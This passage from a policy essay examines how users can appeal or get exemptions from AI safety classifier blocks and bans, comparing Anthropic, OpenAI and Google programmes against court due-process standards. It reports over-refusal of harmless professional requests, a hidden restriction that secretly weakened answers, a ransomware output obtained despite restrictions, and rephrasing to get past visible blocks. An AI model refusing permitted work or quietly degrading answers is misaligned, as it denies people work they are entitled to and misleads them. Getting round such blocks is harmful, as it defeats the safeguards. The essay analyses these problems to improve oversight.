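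Audits can also reveal that an appeals process is defective, which a user who loses one appeal can't tell. According to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, internal complaint handling was among the duties that drew the most negative opinions when auditors examined the largest platforms' compliance with the Act.

But evidence only helps if the company acts on it. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out. EFF asked platforms in 2020 to make their pandemic-era automation transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In 2026 it said the automation was permanent and many of the safeguards were still not in place.

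An AI developer could learn a lot from very few appeals. If a classifier blocks 10,000 harmless requests and users successfully appeal 100 of them, those appeals correct 1% of the mistakes. But if half of the appeals concern lab results, one badly written rule may be causing thousands of the blocks, and rewriting it would also help the people it blocked who never appealed.

Even failed appeals are useful. If virologists keep losing because the rule covers their questions, the developer at least learns how the rule hinders their work. The developer would also need to check a random sample of blocked requests, including those from people who gave up, because the people who appeal are not typical.

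## Present routes for appeal and exemption, measured against the courts' requirements

In April 2026 Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, refused to help a security specialist look for patterns in the new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run when a programmer saves changes to a project. The error message cited "violative cyber content", linked to an exemption request form and suggested switching to an older model. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports getting approval a few days later.

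That was much better notice than British internet users got from a false "404" page. But the message offered no way to object that the classifier had misjudged an ordinary programming question. Helton had to apply for permission as a security professional.

As of December 2026, a blocked user can report a mistake or apply to a verified access programme, which loosens safety classifiers for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A banned user can appeal the ban.

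### Reporting a wrong block

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided cybersecurity blocks into two categories. "Prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, has almost no legitimate purpose, and Anthropic blocked it for everyone. "High risk dual use", such as exploiting a vulnerability, also helps defenders, so verified users could get those blocks lifted. Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. Both groups could submit a report or appeal form after checking that they were signed in to the right organisation and that their work really was dual use. Anthropic did not promise a reply and described the feedback as a way to refine its safeguards, so the form is more useful as evidence about the classifier than as a remedy for the person who fills it in.

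The December version of the programme's rules does not mention the form. It tells approved users who are still blocked to check their settings and level of access, and rejected applicants to apply again. Anthropic also accepts emails about safety mechanisms that cause problems for users, and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem.

OpenAI asks members of its cybersecurity programme to contact Support if it blocks a clearly defensive request. It asks them to send the exact error, the time, a short redacted description of the task, and whether they own the systems or have permission to test them. It also warns them not to send secrets, exploit targets or other people's confidential data. This warning is sensible, but it may force users to leave out the details that would prove their request was legitimate. OpenAI sets no deadline for a reply.

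### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme began with a single level of access and has had three since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels, which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and are open only to paying customers. They do not cover Fable, although it has the same underlying model as Mythos.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
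|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

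To get Defense Access, individuals must show a passport or other government photo ID and describe their security work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give a legal name, address and registration number. Applicants need multi-factor login and must replace API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require a login method that resists phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys. This strictness makes sense because anyone who steals a verified account also gets its looser classifiers.

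Red Team Access requires much more. A company's own red team, meaning staff who attack its systems with permission to find weaknesses, must prove that the company runs a serious security programme. It can do so with a current security certificate or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supply professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. The company must run background checks and keep the work on devices it controls.

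A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or credit for a recently published vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent proof of work for a client. Anthropic warns meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

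Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems, and list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Organisations already in Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic programme for securing critical software, keep their access to current models without a new review.

An applicant rejected by Anthropic can keep using the generally available models and can reapply after seven days. At the lowest tier, if Anthropic meets its target both times, a person could be rejected, wait, reapply and get a second decision within eleven days. This is fast by the courts' standards. US customs officials had 14 days just to file suit over seized photographs.

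But these are only targets, and Anthropic has changed them repeatedly, from two business days in July to seven in October and then to the current times. When it misses one, all it does is tell applicants they don't need to reapply or contact support. A film board that missed its deadline could not simply keep blocking the film.

Anthropic promises applicants an email with a decision or a request for more information, but doesn't promise individual reasons. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave some general reasons why it might reject an organisation: its main business isn't defence, Anthropic can't confirm its identity, or a government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic also takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant can replace a weak certificate with a better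 one, but reapplying can do little if Anthropic is worried about the applicant's country or customers.

After approval, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This improves on the October version, which did not limit this power to policy violations. It is also more specific than the mayor's power in *Lakewood* to impose any permit condition that seemed necessary and reasonable, but Anthropic alone decides whether a violation has occurred.

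The government's role in the top tier raises the problem of state action again. If Anthropic consults officials but decides for itself, a rejected applicant has no First Amendment claim. If officials can veto an application, the applicant may have one, and the *Freedman* safeguards could apply. The published rules leave unclear whether officials have a veto. The top tier is also the only tier without a deadline, although its applicants have the best constitutional argument for one.

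### Exemptions for biologists

Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place. In August, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that a separate programme for life scientists, also developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic expected to open enrolment to more scientists soon. The result is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic says gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work".

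This is the right kind of remedy for the vaccine researcher because an exemption can be granted without anyone finding a mistake. But exemptions have been slow to arrive, and two months after Fable 5's launch, only the first few scientists had a way around the restriction on professional work.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company, though OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. The application form, *Trusted access for biology research*, requires institutions to give warranties about matters such as misconduct policies, whistleblower channels and controls against rogue employees. The approved uses are broad and include vaccine development. OpenAI relies on the institution to supervise its staff because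 the text of a request doesn't show whether the user is supervised.

### Daybreak and Fairwind

TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that OpenAI counts thousands of users of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Of the programme's two tiers, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, while Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks and gives access to specialised cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Red is for organisations, which go through business verification and then a review of their eligibility and suitability.

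Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for a plan, buy a physical security key and verify their identity. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users, so an approved individual gets fewer refusals only on older models. Among other factors, OpenAI weighs the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A famous researcher could probably show that, but a competent beginner might not know how.

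An applicant who fails verification may get another attempt, but OpenAI's Support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, one applicant reports passing the identity check and then learning that the account might be ineligible. Support allegedly replied that it could not find out what was wrong or escalate the case. The post fits OpenAI's own description of what Support can do.

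OpenAI also removed some Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and accepted that the error was its own, but still told those users to verify again and reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. The case for putting the burden on the company seems especially strong when the company caused the problem.

Google's nearest equivalent, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, accepts only organisations. It gives governments, hospitals, telecoms companies and other high-priority defenders early access to advanced cybersecurity models. Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and "record of ethical operations". It promises to respond to eligible applicants as soon as it can. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters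 Preview* (2026) reported that Google had published no selection criteria for the model it was then offering to governments and trusted partners. Fairwind mainly gives defenders a head start, and it would not help someone whose ordinary question Gemini had wrongly refused.

### Appealing a ban

Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews the appeal forms that banned users submit. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review from the login screen. Users can also contest a warning by email, so they can object before they lose anything. Anthropic sets no deadline for any of these reviews, and a notice above the appeal form warns of slow replies after a recent launch.

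Publicity may help users regain access faster. Anthropic cut off a company, Belo, including more than 60 employee accounts, and restored access after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive. The story had spread widely by the time access returned, so it is unclear whether Anthropic restored the accounts because of the appeal or the bad press. Other users claimed online that they had been submitting the same appeal form for months without success.

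Banned users filed 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 and won 1,500, about 4% (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of 2025, they filed 52,000 and won 1,700, about 3% (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the newest figures, published in July (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
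|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | About 4 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | About 3 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | About 3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | About 11 |

These figures cover only banned accounts, so they don't measure how often Anthropic corrects a single refusal. Even for bans, a low reversal rate could mean that nearly all of them were right, or that reviewers seldom look closely enough to find the wrong ones. Social media platforms in Europe reversed 39% of the decisions users complained about, but that is a poor comparison because most of those decisions probably concerned individual posts.

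Appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeeded three times as often in 2026 as in the previous half-year. Anthropic also banned about eight times as many accounts, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, at about 3.5%. Either the new bans were less accurate, or Anthropic's reviewers had become more willing to admit mistakes, which would suggest that they had rejected good appeals before. One faulty detection rule could also have produced most of the reversals. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the reasons for bans and reversals.

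If every reversal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months, or about 0.4% of the accounts it banned. If people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as people who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It would be higher if reviewers wrongly upheld some bans.

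OpenAI can refuse further appeals after rejecting the first. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, another unverified forum post, a recruiter describes pasting CVs from job applicants who worked in security into ChatGPT. The CVs included phrases such as "exploit development". OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse", rejected the appeal and refused to consider another. The recruiter had seen other users quote the same rejection and doubted that a person had read the appeal. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the company allegedly sent a similar final rejection and reversed it the next day, so a refusal to consider further appeals doesn't prove that the first review was careful.

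### The restriction nobody could appeal

All these routes depend on users knowing about the restriction, which the hidden limits on Fable 5's answers about AI development prevented.

According to Goldman, Anthropic at first defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The day after launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, adding that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

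A visible restriction would plausibly have to block more of the harmless requests near its boundary than a hidden one to give the same protection. Someone trying to get round a hidden safeguard may not realise it has been triggered, and so has no reason to change the request. A visible block reveals roughly where the boundary is, so the person can keep rephrasing until something gets through.

Notice therefore burdens harmless users, but in this case the burden seems justified. Even if visibility tripled the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected to affect, only about one request in 1,000 would be affected. A researcher who sees a block can go to another model, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days building on it or blame their own idea when it fails.

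Neither of Anthropic's verification programmes covers work on competing AI models, so those researchers gained notice but no exemption.

### Six requirements, five routes

The first four rows of the table come from *Freedman*. The right to reasons comes from Nunziato's work on internet filters, and the limit on discretion from *Lakewood*. The first two columns cover both Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Requirement | Reporting a wrong block | Appealing a ban | Anthropic's cyber programme | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind |
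|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden: the company must justify the restriction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Time limit: the company must decide by a fixed date | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Interim restraint: the restriction is brief or eases during review | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Independent decision: an outsider decides | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reasons: the user learns why | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
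| Bounded discretion: published criteria limit the decision | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

None of the routes fully meets any of the requirements. Anthropic's cyber programme partly meets the time limit because it sets targets for two of its three tiers. It also eases interim restraints by giving an organisation that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one immediate access to the lower one, while Anthropic reviews the rest.

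The marks for reasons are fairly generous. Anthropic's API often gives the category of a block, and OpenAI's ban notices can include one too, as in the "Cyber Abuse" notice. Users then know what the company suspected, but not what in their request or account caused the suspicion. Daybreak applicants can see whether a missing security key or an ineligible plan is holding them up, but OpenAI won't explain a failed identity check.

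The burden of proof is harder to shift to Anthropic for an exemption than for an ordinary block. Anthropic can't know who applicants are until they supply some evidence, so it is reasonable to require that first. After that, Anthropic could take on the burden by promising access to any organisation that supplies the listed evidence, unless it finds a specific reason to refuse. This promise would replace its warning that the evidence doesn't guarantee approval, and would leave the safety margin unchanged for everyone else.

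*Freedman* required a judge independent of the government, so the US government's part in reviewing Specialized Access does not count as an independent decision. Officials may know more than Anthropic about threats to power grids, but their job is not to protect the applicant.

### Licensing people instead of requests

If Maryland's film board had licensed *Revenge at Daybreak*, it would have been approving the film, not Ronald Freedman's character. In a verified access programme, the developer checks a person or an organisation, then loosens the classifier for a whole range of their future requests. A verified user can therefore get an answer to a prompt that is refused when an unverified user sends it.

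Helton compares this with the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must identify account holders, learn their normal activity and examine high-risk customers more closely. When Helton tested the programme, Claude Code wrote ransomware even though the approval in April excluded it. This was one person's test of an older model, and Anthropic has since tightened the programme, but it does show that identifying a customer doesn't stop the customer from misusing what they get.

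Verifying users gives the developer information that the request itself lacks. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged about 10,000 harmless requests and 9.9 harmful ones, so about 0.1% of flagged requests were harmful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a verification programme admits the senders of 90% of those harmless requests and only 1% of the harmful ones. Among verified users, about one flagged request in 90,000 would be harmful. Unverified users would send about 1,000 harmless flagged requests and 9.8 harmful ones, so about 1% of their flagged requests would be harmful.

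If a wrong answer is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, then before verification, blocking all these requests was about as bad as answering them. With verification, the better choice is clearly to answer verified users and block the others. Verified users benefit greatly, because their 9,000 requests now get through. The remaining 1,000 requests are as harmless as before, but the developer now has a much better reason to block them, because the people who could prove their good intentions have left the group. The effect depends on how many users verify. If verified users sent only a tenth of the harmless requests, the risk among everyone else would hardly change.

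American courts might accept weaker safeguards for a check on people, as Justice O'Connor did in *FW/PBS* when Dallas officials were reviewing applicants' general qualifications. A company registration or professional certificate is a qualification of that kind, but an applicant's value to "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" leaves too much to the reviewer's judgement to count as one. People need these licences only because a classifier has already restricted their subject. If a government ran the system, I think a court should consider the classifier and the licence check together and require the full safeguards.

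Anonymous users have no route to an exemption. Someone who suspects their government has put spyware on their phone might want help analysing it, which Defense Access covers, but they may have good reasons not to send a passport photo to an American company. Anthropic requires data retention for the programme to monitor misuse, with exceptions for some organisations, so the applicant would also be handing over a record of the investigation. OpenAI can't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable.

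People without an employer can get the lower tiers if they identify themselves. But an experienced freelancer can't apply to either Anthropic or OpenAI as an individual for the tier that allows exploit writing. Setting up a company may not help, since Anthropic's route for small testing firms requires two certified testers. A sole trader would instead need one of the stronger credentials, such as having the firm credited by name with finding a vulnerability. An independent biologist has no institution to give OpenAI the warranties it asks for.

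Some of this is justified, because an employer can supervise its staff, keep records and lose its own access if one of them misuses the model. An individual who can only show a passport offers none of these safeguards. But affiliation is only a rough guide to trustworthiness, and it favours people who already have good jobs. The process also doesn't help someone with a single question, who could probably find the answer elsewhere before Anthropic finished checking their identity.

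## Who could review an AI refusal, and how fast

A second AI model could review a blocked request in seconds, but it may repeat the original mistake, and the same company controls it. A judge is independent but usually takes months. Company staff and outside dispute bodies are in between on both speed and independence. Which of them could do the job depends partly on how many people appeal.

### How many reviewers?

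Suppose a developer blocks one million requests a day, users appeal 0.1% of the blocks, and a person spends ten minutes on each appeal. The 1,000 daily appeals would take about 167 hours to review, so the developer would need about 21 full-time reviewers. If users appealed 2% of the blocks, it would need about 417. Users also hit blocks at weekends, so if reviewers work five days a week, the totals rise to about 29 and 583.

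The closest real appeal rate is for account bans. Users appealed about 3.5% of the bans that Anthropic imposed in the first half of 2026, and at that rate this example would require about 730 reviewers. The rate for blocked prompts could be lower, though pressing a button is easier than filling in a form. The load can also change quickly. Anthropic's ban appeals rose nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next, which would raise the number of full-time reviewers needed from about 8 to about 64 if each appeal took ten minutes.

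If review costs $50 an hour, each appeal would cost a little over $8. Reviewing 1,000 appeals a day would cost about $3 million a year, and reviewing 20,000 a day would cost about $61 million. The largest developers could easily afford the first and probably the second, so cost alone doesn't justify having no human review.

### A second model

Developers already use a quick second check, but they run it before blocking an exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of Anthropic's two-stage check, in which about 10% of traffic reached the stronger second classifier. Anthropic tested a later version on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models.

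This removes mistakes that a weak classifier makes and a stronger one doesn't. An appeal has to catch the remaining mistakes, and another model will do that only if it tends to fail on different requests.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families. When two models are each wrong with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the probability that both are wrong is

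*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose a classifier and a reviewing model each wrongly block 10% of a set of awkward but harmless questions. If their errors were independent, the reviewing model would uphold only 10% of the classifier's wrong blocks. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activations. If the errors were correlated to the same degree, a reviewing model from the same family would uphold 42% of the wrong blocks, and one from a different family, such as another company's model, would uphold 33%.

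The benefit in their own data was even smaller. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a different method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The models were judging factual claims, so the figures for refusals could be different.

Using better models as reviewers may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all of one specialised AI judge's confident errors.

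A model that reviews an appeal in the same session also reads whatever the user adds after the refusal. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 130 requests, such as insurance claims, that written rules clearly required them to deny because one piece of evidence was missing. In all seven model settings compared, the reviewers approved requests more often when the user made an unverified claim to have that evidence after a denial than when the claim came with a new request. The difference was 14 to 49 percentage points. Emotional appeals and insults made little difference. The one frontier model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, approved none of the requests.

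Yao and colleagues recommend that companies verify new evidence before a reviewer can consider it. For AI refusals, that means starting a new session with the original request and only verified facts about the user. Checking whether someone is a pharmacist takes time, so a second model can review a refusal quickly only when the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

### People inside and outside the company

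*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professional moderators on 1,500 social media videos. The models were much cheaper, but the moderators were more accurate on complex or nuanced cases. The models tested are now old, and the correct answers were decided by professional reviewers, which favours the human moderators.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues against relying on AI alone, because AI can only look backward while moderation also needs deliberation and appeals. This seems most convincing when a rule blocks a request its writers never considered. Somebody then has to decide whether the rule should cover that request, even if a model can determine whether it does.

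A developer could divide appeals between AI and human reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests using AI for easy cases and having it draft reasons for human experts in hard ones. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) decides whether to involve a person by weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of human review. If a review costs $8 and the AI has a 5% chance of being wrong, a person should review the case whenever a mistake would cost more than $160. If AI settled nine appeals out of ten, the developer would need 42 reviewers instead of 417.

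An AI company's own staff can see its records and ask its engineers what happened, which outsiders often can't. But they answer to an employer that may fear a lawsuit more than an annoyed customer.

An outside body is more independent but much slower. Appeals Centre Europe takes between two weeks and three months to decide a dispute. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, social media companies are to fund it through a fee for each case, and users pay nothing. The Centre saw the disputed material in a small number of account suspensions, and it ruled against the platform in about 35% of those. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed. The companies and users differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that outside reviewers are more willing to overturn a ban.

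| Reviewer | Speed | Cost per case | Independence | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model in the same session | Seconds | Very low | Low, because the company controls it | Repeats the original mistake or believes an unverified claim |
| Company staff | Hours or days, if the company hires enough people | About $8 on the assumptions above | Low, or moderate if they are separate from the rule's authors | Upholds doubtful blocks for fear of liability |
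| Outside dispute body | Two weeks to three months | A fee that the company pays | High, but the company can ignore the decision | Depends on what the company discloses |
| Court | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Highest | Highest, and the company must obey | Little technical knowledge, and too few cases to see a pattern |

No candidate reviewer is both quick and independent. The best compromise is probably to let quick reviewers handle individual requests and slower, more independent ones examine the rules. Courts would mainly handle cases where a government ordered the block or a company broke a promise.

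### Why an appeal needs a true reason

A user who knows only that a request "violated policy" can't tell whether the classifier misread it, the rule is too broad, or they should have applied for verified access. A false reason is worse, because the user wastes the appeal rebutting it. Models' own explanations are unreliable, as the Oversight Board found with political flyers. The reason should therefore come from the record of whichever control blocked the request.

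A true reason for a denial may still be useless to the person denied. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether AI explanations of denied requests tell people what to change. The study turned seven sets of rules, from software access controls and US benefit programmes, into code that gives an exact decision. Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of denials drawn from 420 test cases. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision.

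In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much money and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to disqualify them. The explanation generated by the model Gemma-4-12B included only the money. A family that reduced its assets in response and applied again would be denied again because of the home.

When a denial had several reasons, the five frontier models passed 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest open models passed 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the frontier average fell to 84%. The test is lenient, because an explanation can pass without saying what to change. When three of the smaller models were asked to say exactly what to change, following their advice would have worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

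All 14 open models that had much room to improve gained 14 to 61 percentage points when told to list every rule behind the denial. The one larger open model tested without access to the rules fell from 97% to 58%. A chatbot that has never seen a safety classifier's rules is therefore a poor choice to explain the classifier's blocks.

The study also suggests that a developer should check its notices by asking whether acting on the explanation would work. When AI judges were asked this, the best one distinguished the useful explanations almost perfectly. Judges asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct gave high marks to 84% to 89% of explanations, and their marks barely distinguished the useful ones.

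*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls this kind of help recourse, because it lets people get a better decision in future. The paper defines contestability as providing information that people can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". In its example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts and income is wrong. Advising her to reduce her debts would be recourse, while showing her the figures on file would let her contest the refusal. AI companies mostly offer recourse, such as the link to an exemption form in Helton's error message.

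Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and say contestability requires only the first. Under this standard, which fits well with *Freedman*, the user would have to show only a serious possibility of error, and the developer would then have to justify the block. Huang and Grote would also let people test a limited number of changed versions of their case with help from a case worker, which might suit a suspended business customer but is excessive for one blocked prompt. Detailed reasons also help people who mean harm, so notices on dangerous subjects should give less detail.

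### A pharmacist's question

The following procedure is an illustration, and its deadlines are invented, but companies and scholars have tried or proposed most of its parts.

A hospital pharmacist, using the hospital's account, asks how much of a common painkiller a patient can take before staff should treat it as an overdose. A safety classifier blocks the question.

The pharmacist immediately gets a notice that a classifier stopped the request under a company rule about poisonous doses. The notice includes a button to object, the number of a poison centre because a patient may be waiting, and a crisis line because the same question could come from someone in crisis. Nunziato and SpeechMap have proposed notices that give reasons. Anthropic promised in June to make its hidden restrictions visible, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell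 users*.

Within a minute of the pharmacist pressing the button, a different model reads the question and the rule in a fresh session. It can lift the block if the rule clearly doesn't cover the question, but the rule does cover this one. The pharmacist has added a note about working in a hospital, which the model must ignore until somebody verifies it. The model sends the case and a short summary to a person. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers are the nearest existing equivalent, though users can't ask for them.

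A member of staff who did not write the rule has one working day to decide. The reviewer confirms with the hospital that the account belongs to its pharmacy, then finds that the risk does not exceed the threshold *C*/(*C* + *H*), because the person asking is very unlikely to intend harm, the information is in standard clinical references, and a wrong block could delay treatment. The reviewer lifts the block for the pharmacy's account and gives written reasons. If the reviewer had missed the deadline, the block would have lapsed for this account, but not for anonymous users, some of whom may be in danger. Existing verified access programmes offer the same kind of override, but without a binding deadline.

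The reviewer also notices that the classifier applied the rule correctly, so pharmacists at other hospitals will have the same problem. The team responsible for the rule has thirty days to narrow it or publish a reason for keeping it. The team drafts an exception for clinical questions from verified health organisations and tests the new version on previously blocked requests, both harmless and harmful. Anthropic did something similar when it rewrote its biology rules in August. An outside auditor, as Douek proposed for social media, then checks a random sample of blocks, including those nobody appealed.

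### A political flyer and a virology question

The same steps need different deadlines and defaults for other requests.

| Step | Pharmacist's question | Flyer criticising a president | Virology question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The category and the rule | The same, plus any known law or government request behind it | The category only |
| Second look, within a minute | Lifts blocks that are plainly outside the rule | Tries the same request with another leader's name | Lifts only obvious misfires, such as a question about lab results |
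| Human decision | One working day | One day, including weekends | Ten working days, by a specialist, after an identity check |
| If the company misses the deadline | The block lapses for the verified account | The company must provide the flyer | The block stays, and an outside panel takes the case |
| Review of the rule | Thirty days, then an audit | Regular published comparisons between countries and leaders | Confidential outside review every sixty days |

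The flyer can't cause an epidemic, so the developer should lose when it is unclear whether the refusal was justified, as Maryland's film board did after *Freedman*. Speed matters more because the user may need the flyer for a demonstration that weekend, like the rally in *Carroll*.

The model's training probably caused this refusal, so there may be no written rule to cite. In that case, the notice should say that the model declined and that the company knows of no rule requiring it to. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises research showing that users generally prefer refusals that come with an explanation and an alternative. Trying another leader's name, much as the Oversight Board did, can show that the model is treating similar requests differently. The company can't switch off a trained refusal the way it can switch off a classifier, so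 it may have to give the model new instructions or use a different model. A human reviewer could read the draft before the user gets it, in case it contains a false accusation or could put its author in danger.

Wrongly releasing an answer to the virology question could do much more harm than a long wait. The safety margin therefore stays in place during the review, and researchers get an answer by proving who they are and why they need it, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for biologists. A user who isn't eligible gets only the fallback model's answer, if there is one. Because this individual appeal is weak, an outside panel should review the developer's rule more strictly, looking at the catch rate, the false positive rate and the evidence that the model adds to what people can already find. CAISI's tests of Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards are the nearest precedent, though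 this panel would also have to be independent of the government.
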